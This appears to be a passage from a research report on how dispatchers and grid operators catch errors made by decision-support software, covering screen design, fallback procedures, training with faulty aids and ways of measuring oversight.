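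| Ohio | Alarms stopped without warning | Operators discounted calls from outside, and technicians did not ask them about the alarms | Let trees grow too close to its lines and did not prepare operators to cut demand |
| Marshall | Leak alarms could also result from a bubble | The analyst and shift leads held to one explanation | Tolerated breaches of the ten-minute rule |

A vigilant person acting alone could not easily have put everything right in any of the three cases. A London allocator could not bring back the paper system. The operator at Sarnia could object but could not overrule the analyst in Edmonton. FirstEnergy's operators had the most power to act, but for most of the afternoon they did not know they needed to act.

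None of these systems used machine learning, but some of their failures could happen with any software. Each time, useful evidence came by telephone from people who did not depend on the failing system. Londoners rang to ask where their ambulance was, neighbouring utilities had working alarms, and the caller to Enbridge knew about the oil. Calls like these are easy to treat as interruptions. In the stroke example, the wife's second call is the supervisor's best evidence, and he wastes it if he treats it only as a prompt to open the summary.

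A manual fallback is just as necessary with newer tools. London's ambulance service had another outage on New Year's Day 2017. London Ambulance Service's *New Years Day CAD outage report* (2017) says reviews found that one patient who died may have had their treatment delayed. In the report, the ambulance service accepts that the health service has to plan for dispatch systems to fail.

The older cases are a poorer guide to spotting a mistake. Investigators could trace London's bad allocations to wrong vehicle data, and an engineer could have discovered that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped. A program that has learned from past calls can rank a patient wrongly even when every input is correct and nothing has broken. London's errors also accumulated until everyone in the control room could see them, whereas a single patient ranked too low looks like any other waiting patient. If that patient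 is alone and too ill to ring back, the supervisor may have no reason to open the case.

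## Which changes to the screen and to the division of decisions help people catch errors

A supervisor is more likely to open the case of a wrongly ranked patient if the screen marks the ranking as doubtful. Designers can also have the system explain its recommendation, withhold it until the dispatcher has decided for herself, or offer her several options. Managers can change which decisions reach a person. Very few researchers have tested these safeguards on working dispatchers or grid operators, so much of the evidence comes from pilots and online volunteers.

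### Confidence markers

A confidence marker is a colour, label or percentage that indicates how likely the software's answer is to be right. It helps a dispatcher decide which recommendations to check. The dispatcher in the earlier example, who checks 45 of her 150 recommendations at random, catches 0.63 errors out of three on average. Suppose the software marks 15 recommendations as doubtful, and two of the three errors are among them. She would catch about 1.6 errors in the same time by checking those 15 first and then 30 others.

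Zhang (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that experiments have repeatedly found that people rely on advice more sensibly when they can see the model's uncertainty. But Zhang warns that software can often be wrong with high confidence. A centre can test the confidence figures against its own records. About 900 of every 1,000 recommendations marked "90%" should turn out to be right. It should also check each kind of patient separately. If the software is right for 95% of 800 patients with chest pain and 70% of 200 patients with confusion, the total is 900, but the 90% figure is far too high for the patients with confusion.

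The Swedish ambulance trial comes closest to a field test. Its staff followed the ranking about as often when the marker was orange as when it was red. Every visible ranking had a colour, so the trial did not test whether staff would have done worse without the colours. Reading a colour takes almost no time, but an orange mark still singles out a patient, and someone in a hurry may treat it as an instruction. The software could instead leave all patients unmarked when its confidence is low.

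Screens can also mark single words. Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, designed screens with the staff who coordinate sea rescues from Boston. The transcript underlines words that the speech recognition software rated as uncertain. In their example, a boater radios that he has "no oars", and the screen shows "no, ours" underlined. Underlining might not have helped the stroke patient whose wife said "he's not diabetic", because the software dropped the "not", leaving nothing to underline. The Boston staff also suggested removing the transcript during incoming calls, to reduce distraction and bias. The screens were mock-ups, so nobody knows whether the underlining helps people catch errors.

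### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the dispatcher judge whether the software had a good reason for its recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who read short biographies and used an AI suggestion to decide the profession of the person described. Some also saw which parts of the text had influenced the suggestion. The researchers counted a biography as hard if participants disagreed about it.

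On easy biographies, the explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the explanations tended to have the opposite effect. In a second experiment, with 34 people and an image-recognition task, explanations made no significant difference.

A likely reason is that people can use an explanation only if they already have some idea of the answer. In the carbon monoxide call, the assistant might have explained "stomach illness" by listing dizziness and vomiting. Both symptoms were real and fit the wrong diagnosis, so a call taker who had not thought of the boiler would probably have found the explanation convincing.

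People can also check less carefully as they get used to an AI. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people worked through 50 biographies. As they went on, they agreed with the AI more, including when it was wrong, and spent less time on each decision. This happened even when the researchers split the work into ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

Explanations are more likely to help people catch errors when they make checking easier, Zhang reports, citing work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The Coast Guard screens linked each suggested entry to its source passage in the transcript, and one member of staff liked being able to go straight to the source. In the stroke call, the transcript itself contained the mistake, so the link would have to play the audio. Checking the entry would then mean listening to five seconds of the wife's voice instead of a two-minute recording.

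Reading 150 explanations at five seconds each would take 12.5 of the 34 minutes that the dispatcher has for checking. She will probably stop reading them when calls are waiting, and nobody has yet measured how explanations affect dispatchers in that position.

### A judgement recorded first

Another safeguard is to make dispatchers enter their own choice before the software shows its recommendation. They then have to assess the evidence without knowing what the software recommends. Zhang cites experiments in which people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to choose first, or when they had to wait briefly for the advice. People disliked both requirements. One of these experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues, used a nutrition task, which is very different from dispatch.

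The luggage X-ray experiments described earlier are somewhat closer to control-room work. The aid in those experiments protected people from the effects of time pressure only when its advice came second.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of analysts who sort real cybersecurity alerts from false ones, used interaction logs to count how often an explanation made someone change their first judgement. A dispatch centre that records first judgements could do the same, then check hospital records to see whether the new judgements were better.

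In a quicker version, the dispatcher would state only how sure she is. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an online experiment, participants said whether they knew an answer immediately, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the question. A dispatcher could answer that with one key, but she could do it without examining the case.

### One free ambulance, two designs

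Suppose an ambulance becomes free while two patients are waiting. One is a 74-year-old man with a fever and a cough. The other is a 66-year-old woman with back pain who told the nurse she had fainted in the bathroom. Back pain and fainting together can mean that a major artery is bleeding, but the nurse typed only "back pain since morning". The software ranks the man first.

In the first design, the screen marks the man's name. The dispatcher asks whether any of the nurses object, but the nurse who spoke to the woman is on another call, so the ambulance goes to the man. In the second design, the screen shows both names without a mark, and the dispatcher has to choose first. She has only the notes, so she waits for the nurse, who tells her about the fainting. She picks the woman, and when the software then marks the man, she has a reason to disagree.

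Rounded figures from the Swedish trial give an idea of how the designs would compare over 100 such choices. Suppose the software picks the sicker patient 72 times, staff without it do so 62 times, and the two agree 54 times. Whenever they disagree about two patients, exactly one of them is right. The numbers then fit together in only one way:

- both are right in 44 choices and both wrong in 10;
- the software alone is right in 28;
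- the staff alone are right in 18.

The table uses the trial's accuracy and time for the marked design. For a first judgement, it uses 202 seconds, the time staff needed without a ranking. If staff spend another minute on each of the 46 disagreements, the average rises to about 230 seconds.

| Design | Sicker patient goes first, out of 100 | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| One marked patient | 68 | 96 seconds |
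| Judgement first, and staff always keep their own choice | 62 | 202 seconds |
| Judgement first, and staff settle disagreements no better than by guessing | 67 | 230 seconds |
| Judgement first, and staff always give way to the software | 72 | 202 seconds |
| Judgement first, and staff settle seven in ten disagreements correctly | 76 | 230 seconds |

Having staff record a judgement first therefore helps only if they settle more than 24 of the 46 disagreements correctly. They need to settle more than 28 correctly to do better than the software alone. Nobody has measured whether they can. Neither design helps in the ten choices where staff and the software are both wrong.

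During the extra two minutes, the ambulance also stands idle and everyone in the queue waits longer. That may be acceptable on a quiet evening, but on a busy one staff could enter the first name on the list just to reveal the mark. The centre would then be back to the first design, and its log would record independent judgements that nobody had made.

### Several options, and GridOptions

Software can also offer several answers with the evidence for and against each, so that the operator has to compare them and can reject one without starting from scratch. GridOptions does this for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room, and later "one of the first". A TenneT employee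 co-wrote the paper.

GridOptions looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by rearranging substations. A substation joins its lines through metal bars, and opening the switch between two bars splits it in two, which sends power along other routes at almost no cost. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version, which covers nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's forecast flows are safe. The full method has five steps:

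1. The software calculates approximate flows for every permitted arrangement at each time of the next day, both with everything working and after the loss of any one element.
2. It keeps arrangements that avoid overloads for long stretches, and makes sure that every time of day has several.
3. It strings these arrangements together into plans for the whole day.
4. It groups similar plans and picks the best few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
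5. It recalculates the flows for those plans with the simulator that operators already use.

Building the plans is like finding the shortest route on a map. With ten arrangements and 24 hours, there are 10²⁴ possible plans, but the software can find the best one by scoring only the 100 possible moves between each hour and the next, or 2,300 moves, and choosing the sequence with the lowest total. The score combines the load on the lines, the amount of switching and the complexity of the arrangement. The software repeats the search with different random weights on these three factors. A heavy weight on switching produces a plan that changes the grid very little, while a heavy weight on load produces one that switches more often and relieves the lines better.

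Operators see a table of plans against times of day. For each plan and time, it shows the highest line load, the number of substations to change and the number of open switches, with values above the warning thresholds in yellow or red. The plan that operators prefer, which keeps every switch closed, appears alongside for comparison. In one published example, the loss of one element would overload a line during many hours under that plan, but at only one time under an alternative. Operators can open a plan to see the load on each line and which switches to change.

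Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. TenneT gave its operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than new ones every day, because the calculation took too long and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use one. The software recalculates how the shortlisted plans would perform on the next day's forecast, and TenneT updates the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Operators can therefore do most of the work of understanding a plan when they are not in a hurry.

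Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks without failing any, and four needed no help. The average score was 90 out of 100, while trust in AI tools was more moderate, at 69. Three operators also rated workload and usability, which scored zero and 92 respectively. The researchers had chosen two of those three for their excellent results in the first round.

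The evaluation showed that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would notice a bad plan, because it included no case in which the tool offered a poor solution. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that evidence for and against each option reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on advice, but the evaluation measured neither. Comparing options would also not expose a mistake that they share. Every plan in the table uses the same forecast, so if the forecast has too little sun over the solar parks, the loads are wrong in every plan. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* lists measures of uncertainty among the things GridOptions still needs. It also suggests letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, which would combine a choice of options with having operators make their own judgement first.

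The quality of the options is also hard to judge from outside. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses objectives from GridOptions but makes no numerical comparison with the tool. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that similar products remain in test environments or have a limited role in control rooms. None yet handles overheating, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

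The time available to choose a plan is also limited. TenneT's operators can wait about an hour for an answer in the evening, but the operator with a fallen tree and an overloaded line had twenty minutes. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a demonstration assistant for live operation. Its user also chooses among suggested actions, and may have anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to do so. With five minutes left, a table of 25 plans could be worse than a single good one. Koster's master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), proposes screens that change with the urgency of the situation.

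### Help before the decision

Zhang argues that a finished recommendation comes too late, because the person must then reason backwards from an answer she had no part in reaching. Software could help earlier, while she is still working out what is going on. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator.

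The pilots had to divert to another airport in three scenarios. Each pilot used one of four versions of a planning tool. The simplest version only listed nearby airports and their data. The second also recommended airports once an emergency began. The third didn't recommend airports, but gave hints throughout the flight about possible problems with each one, such as a storm on the route. The fourth gave both hints and recommendations.

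In one scenario, the software rated Hanover best but did not account for heavy traffic there. Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots with the plain list. Pilots with hints, with or without recommendations, avoided Hanover more often than those with recommendations alone, but less often than those with the plain list. With about eight pilots per version, the size of these differences is uncertain. The scenario tested only what happens when the software is wrong.

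The recommendations did not save time compared with the hints, because pilots used the time they gained to review the recommendations. The combined version produced faster decisions in one scenario, where the recommendation confirmed a plan pilots had already prepared. But when something interrupted them between normal flight and the emergency, they tended to return to working backwards from the software's answer, and interruptions are routine in a dispatch centre.

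Unlike a pilot, a dispatcher also has no hour of calm before each call. But some of her work is continuous, and a map that shows throughout her shift which districts are about to lose their last ambulance would help her plan before the next emergency. During a call, software could suggest a question instead of a diagnosis. Zhang cites a hospital tool that researchers redesigned to recommend laboratory tests that would make a diagnosis of sepsis less uncertain. In the carbon monoxide call, the equivalent would be "Does anyone else at home feel ill?" This takes a few seconds to ask, and the answer would have been useful even if the software had identified the wrong illness.

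### Clear cases for the machine, doubtful ones for people

A confidence score can also determine whether the software or a person makes a decision. In the Swedish data, letting the software decide only when it was confident would have been almost as accurate as letting it decide every time. People may also prefer this arrangement. In the test-marking workshops, Faas and colleagues found that participants felt better about concentrating on borderline answers than about checking everything.

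However, Zhang's volunteers relied on advice least sensibly when decisions were hard. A dispatcher who receives only doubtful cases, each with the software's weak guess attached, may follow the guess too often. Centres could try hiding the guess in those cases. The dispatcher would also see fewer ordinary cases, and so get less practice in recognising unusual ones.

The arrangement is most likely to fail on a busy night. Suppose the software passes 40% of its choices to one dispatcher, who needs 200 seconds for each. If there are ten choices in an hour, she gets four, which take 13 minutes, but if there are 60, she gets 24, which would take 80 minutes. Her manager could send help or lower the confidence that the software needs before it decides alone. Lowering it needs no extra staff that night but leaves the software to decide the cases it is worst at, so the centre should agree beforehand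 who will take the excess.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for a power grid assistant that alerts the operator early when its confidence in its next action is low, so that the operator has time to take over.

### Limits the software cannot exceed

Engineers can rule out some serious, predictable errors in advance. GridOptions discards any arrangement with more than three open switches between busbars, and any in which the loss of one element would cut off part of the grid. Operators never see these plans, even those that would greatly reduce the load on a line. The limits take none of the operator's time and don't depend on how alert the operator is.

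Reuter-Oppermann, Morana and Hottum, in *Towards Designing an Assistant for Semi-Automatic EMS Dispatching* (2017), propose a similar limit for ambulances. For a patient who is not in danger, their assistant may send a slightly more distant ambulance that can still arrive within the legally required time, to keep the nearest one free for the next emergency. For a life-threatening call, it must always send the nearest free ambulance. They had not yet tested the design.

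Such a rule depends on the call being labelled correctly. If the software has classed a heart attack as a question about pharmacies, the rule for life-threatening calls never applies. The rule itself can also be wrong. Reuter-Oppermann and colleagues cite older research showing that sending the nearest ambulance is not always best for the service as a whole.

### A pause before an irreversible action

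A pause before an irreversible action gives people a last chance to stop it. The best evidence for a pause is the finding, mentioned earlier, that students checked for longer when an aid would act after a delay unless they vetoed it, but that finding is hard to interpret. Nobody seems to have tested such a pause in dispatch.

Pausing before every ambulance dispatch would be a poor idea. If the software held each of 150 dispatches in a shift for 20 seconds, patients would wait a combined 50 minutes longer. Catching one wrong dispatch that would have delayed help by ten minutes does not justify that wait. A pause makes more sense before rare actions, such as permanently closing a call or cutting power to a district. For the man with the aching jaw, the assistant could have kept the call on a list for a minute while a person glanced at the summary, though this would have helped only if the summary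 mentioned his jaw.

More time does not by itself make people change their minds. The staff who restarted the broken pipeline at Marshall had all night to think, but they kept to their first explanation, a bubble in the line. A better lock would have kept the pumps off until someone outside the control room had inspected the line, or at least until someone with no stake in the bubble theory had agreed to the restart. Managers would also need to know whenever anyone bypassed the lock, or staff could end up disregarding it as they did Enbridge's ten-minute rule.

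### Automatic return to manual work

Software can hand work back to people when it detects that its data are unreliable, for instance because ambulance positions are ten minutes old. A separate program should watch for failures that the main one cannot report. At FirstEnergy, a monitor that expected a test alarm every minute and sounded a horn when none came could have alerted the operators almost at once that their alarms had stopped. Such a monitor would not detect the error if a ranking program ran normally but underrated one kind of patient.

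*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* recommends that a faulty system fall back to lower degrees of automation. A dispatch centre that loses its ranking software might keep using the map and the transcripts, then switch to paper if those fail too. London's ambulance service had no such intermediate steps when its dispatch system failed in October 1992.

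People are often least prepared when they have to take over from the software. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that operators in a simulated control room could become less aware of the situation as they came to depend on AI advice. Staff therefore need a short written summary of where every crew is and who is waiting, and recent practice in using it. The software can print this summary every few minutes while it still works.

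They also need enough colleagues to do the work by hand if the software fails. In the earlier example, six dispatchers have 72 working hours between them in a shift and spend 68.6 of those on work other than checking recommendations. If each of the shift's 900 decisions takes a minute longer by hand, that adds 15 hours, and the room needs seven people. Someone on call at home may take an hour to arrive. Until then, the supervisor can take a desk, the centre can stop answering its non-emergency line, and a neighbouring centre can take some of the 911 calls if it has agreed to beforehand. A centre that cut its sixth post when it bought an assistant would be two people short if both programs failed.

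## How to train for machine errors and measure whether staff catch them

Extra staff can replace failed software only if they still know how to do its work, and a marked ranking helps only if the dispatcher can tell whether it is wrong. A centre can prepare staff for both by having them practise first with a tool that makes mistakes and then without it. Counting overrides is not enough to show whether the training worked, because an operator can override often and usually be wrong.

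### Practising on a tool that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested such training in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using a version of the simulated life-support system from the other Berlin experiments. When the aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all 23 students that the aid could fail. About half of them then trained with an aid that gave no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had spotted faults. For the others, the aid handled all ten correctly.

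Everyone then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid gave no output on the tenth and thirteenth faults, and a wrong diagnosis on the last.

| Result | Trained with silent failures | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second silent failure | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

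The training prevented many omission errors at the first silent failure, although each group had only about ten students. At the second failure, students who had only been warned did nearly as well, presumably because they had now experienced one themselves. Training lets staff experience their first silent failure where it harms nobody.

The training had no effect on commission errors. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings that would have exposed it. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had trained with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look around any more than other students while the aid was quiet.

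A dispatch centre would need separate exercises for each kind of software error, because practice at rejecting false cardiac arrest alerts would not teach a call taker to listen for an arrest that the software misses.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the experiment with 88 students described earlier, in which one early wrong diagnosis made students check more for the rest of a two-hour session. The students took the test on the day they trained, so their results are a poor guide to how they would check over the following month. A longer gap may weaken the effect. In another simulator experiment, 45 people each trained with an aid that was perfect, sometimes misdiagnosed faults or sometimes missed them, and took the test a week later. The differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test, and people who had trained with missed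 faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Centres should expect to repeat the training, but these experiments give no basis for choosing between a monthly and a yearly refresher.

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still missed the first silent failure. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), also describe the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent.

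Comparing trained people with untrained ones is not enough to show whether training helps people catch machine errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public, but the cadets were at least as reluctant to follow correct advice. Cadets also differ from the public in age and in how the academy selects them, so training may explain little of the difference.

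Staff also need practice with the version of the tool they will use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system. It describes a software update that Tesla sent to two million cars in December 2023, during an investigation into drivers' misuse of its driver-assistance system. Drivers received an optional text summary and no training. A supplier could change a ranking program overnight in much the same way. A centre could ask its dispatchers to catch a set of known errors before they start using the new version.

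### Practising without the tool

Staff also need to practise working without the tool in case it fails. Manzey and colleagues found that students who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual work. In a drill, dispatchers might spend an hour tracking crews and choosing ambulances from a paper list. A good drill would start unannounced, perhaps with a frozen map, so that staff have to notice the failure themselves.

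Based on the Swedish figures, staff who lost the ranking during a drill on live calls would make about six fewer correct choices in every 100 and take nearly two minutes longer over each choice. A centre can avoid most of these errors and delays by replaying a recorded shift in a training room instead. The supervisor can time how long the team takes to notice the failure, then compare the team's list of crew locations with where the crews really were.

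### A course for grid operators

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trains grid operators in a simulated control room at its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center (EIOC). *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes earlier work there with four utilities. During simulated events, a trainer asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The researchers concluded that this measure of awareness missed part of the operators' thinking, which was largely about what to do. Operators also found alarms hard to manage, especially if they rotated between stations. The researchers suggested using the same terms everywhere and linking help files to alarms.

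The laboratory's current project is a course in critical thinking, which includes 12 hours of training in Fallon's example. Operators first handle a simulated event without guidance. They then take lessons in assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action, and finish with a case study involving several operators.

The researchers plan to log which displays each operator opens after an event, such as the loss of a generator, and compare the sequence with an ideal one. Suppose the ideal is alarms, network diagram, generation and voltage, and an operator opens alarms, generation, network diagram and weather. Three displays match, one is missing (voltage) and one is extra (weather), so her content score is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. She opened generation before the network diagram, so at most two of the three matching displays are in the ideal order, and her order score is 2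 ÷ 3, or 67%.

Such a log contains much more information than an override count, but it could still mislead. The Berlin students sometimes opened the right reading without taking it in. Opening extra displays also lowers the content score, even if an operator opened one because she doubted the software's diagnosis.

Fallon also describes AI literacy training that can use examples from a particular tool. Operators sort and annotate cases that the tool classified correctly and incorrectly to learn where it tends to make mistakes. This part of the work is closest to training for machine errors, but Fallon does not report whether operators then catch more of them.

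### Two operators who override equally often

Staff with equal override rates can differ greatly in the quality of their oversight, as the two dispatchers described earlier did despite equal compliance. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrides 60 in total. Assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision.

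| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 30 | 55 |
| Errors left | 20 + 30 = 50 | 45 + 55 = 100 |
| Detection rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| False-override rate | 30 of 950 (3.2%) | 55 of 950 (5.8%) |

Anna and Ben both have an override rate of 6%. The machine alone would make 50 errors. Anna's overrides don't reduce that number, and Ben's double it to 100.

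*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. Suppose every recommendation gives the operator some degree of doubt, wrong ones give her more on average, and she overrides when her doubt passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between her average doubt about wrong recommendations and about right ones. Her response bias depends on where she sets the threshold.

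If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, sensitivity is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. Anna's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.86) = 2.11, and Ben's is −1.28 − (−1.57) = 0.29. A sensitivity of zero means an operator cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

At his current sensitivity, Ben would have to override about 460 correct recommendations to catch 60% of the wrong ones. Until training improves his sensitivity, he would make fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

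Anna could make fewer errors in total by overriding less often. With a stricter threshold, she would override about 18 wrong recommendations and 6 right ones, leaving 38 errors instead of 50. But she would let 32 wrong recommendations through instead of 20. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as a needless override, her present threshold is better (130 units of harm against 166). A centre should decide how much harm each kind of mistake does before it tells staff to override more or less.

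Neither rate shows whether the software caused a mistake, since Ben might have made many of the same errors working alone. To find out, a centre would have to record staff's judgements before they see the software's advice, then count the correct ones they reverse after seeing wrong advice, as Rosbach and colleagues did.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

A centre can combine several sources of evidence to calculate such rates for its own staff.

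| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool unseen beside staff | How often the tool is wrong, and on which cases | How staff respond to it |
| Planting errors in simulations | Both rates, with known answers | How staff behave on a real shift |
| Reviewing overrides and acceptances | Both rates in real work | Cases on which reviewers cannot agree |
| Following outcomes | What happened to the patient or the grid | What would have happened otherwise |

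Shadow running, in which the software processes live cases but staff do not see its output, can reveal a bad tool before anyone relies on it. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that scored 0.90 in earlier tests but only 0.50 on live cases. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The live cases differed from the earlier ones in the infants' ages, the side of the blockage and the format of the images.

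*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital project that, in preparing for live use, hid the software's output from clinicians and reviewed it afterwards. The project used the results to choose settings and prepare a safety case. A dispatch centre that did the same would also collect real wrong recommendations to use in training exercises.

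Simulations show with more certainty whether staff catch errors, because the trainer knows which recommendations are wrong. But if 2% of recommendations are wrong in real work, a realistic session with 50 recommendations would contain only one error. Trainers will have to plant more, which may make staff more suspicious than they are on a normal shift. In theory, this shifts their threshold for rejecting a recommendation more than their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (d′), so d′ may carry over to real work better than the detection rate does.

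Trainers should not plant errors in live medical calls, because a deliberately lowered priority could kill a caller who never agreed to take part in a test. The field test of ambulance assignment described earlier is about the most a centre could do.

Reviews of real decisions avoid that problem, as long as reviewers look at acceptances as well as overrides. A review of overrides alone would find the 30 correct recommendations that Anna rejected but miss the 20 wrong ones she accepted. If a colleague accepted every recommendation, that would also leave 50 errors, and the same review would find none of them.

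A random sample of acceptances would correct this, but it would have to be large. Sixty of Anna's 940 acceptances would include about one error on average, and 60 of Ben's about three, which is too few errors to distinguish Anna's performance from Ben's. Pooling everyone's decisions would give a usable figure for the whole room much sooner.

Reviewers should also not assume that either the operator or the machine is right. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) warn that close agreement between staff and software may reflect overreliance. They also cite a study of software that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the software and people. It would help if reviewers judged each case before learning what the machine recommended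 or what the operator did.

Some cases will stay unresolved. Suppose reviewers cannot agree whether another 20 recommendations that Anna accepted were wrong. Her detection rate would be 43% (30 of 70) if all 20 were wrong and 60% if none were, so the centre should report a range of 43% to 60%.

Outcomes matter most, and the European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight by its positive effect on them. But Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a successful intervention can make a good prediction look bad. If software correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating and an early ambulance saves him, it may look from the record as if he was never in danger. Randomly showing or hiding the recommendation, as the Swedish researchers did, helps to separate the accuracy of the prediction from the effect of the intervention. Grid engineers can also reload the saved state of the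 network and simulate the action that the operator rejected.

A small centre cannot do all of this alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether overseers detect wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap but does not show whether anyone would press the stop button in time. Tests require specialists, and a centre may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the results are unclear.

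### Measuring without punishing overrides

If managers rank dispatchers by their false-override rate, the safest choice for a dispatcher is to accept every recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overriding a tool should not harm anyone's career where managers measure throughput. A centre could, for instance, exclude the time spent checking a recommendation from a dispatcher's average call length. It could also use pooled figures to judge the tool and the staffing, and use individual results only for coaching, since one person's figures are usually too uncertain to support discipline.

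Managers can also make staff too ready to override the machine. Kahn and colleagues contrast two American air-defence systems. Training and procedures favoured the machine in the Army's Patriot and the person in the Navy's AEGIS, and accidents happened with both.

### When to change how the tool is used

A centre should decide in advance which findings will make it restrict or stop using a tool, because managers who have just paid for it will be tempted to explain away bad results. If a tool is normally wrong 2% of the time and the centre reviews 200 randomly chosen recommendations each week, the centre should expect about four errors. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 100, so ten would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

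That rule would work badly for rare emergencies, because a week's sample might include only one or two strokes. One serious error that nobody can explain should be enough to stop recommendations for that kind of patient. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends a diagnostic tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the supplier, and a committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients.

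If the software works well but staff who use it, like Ben, make more errors than it would alone, the centre should first look at the training, the screen and the workload, because switching the software off may be the wrong remedy. The centre might also let the software decide some cases alone, as long as staff overrides in those cases are not the ones that prevent the worst harm.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine work, so centres will have few examples to copy. After a major update or a change in the incoming data, a tool should at least go back to shadow running. The kidney model's team corrected the problems it had found and tested the model silently on two more sets of patients, where the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.
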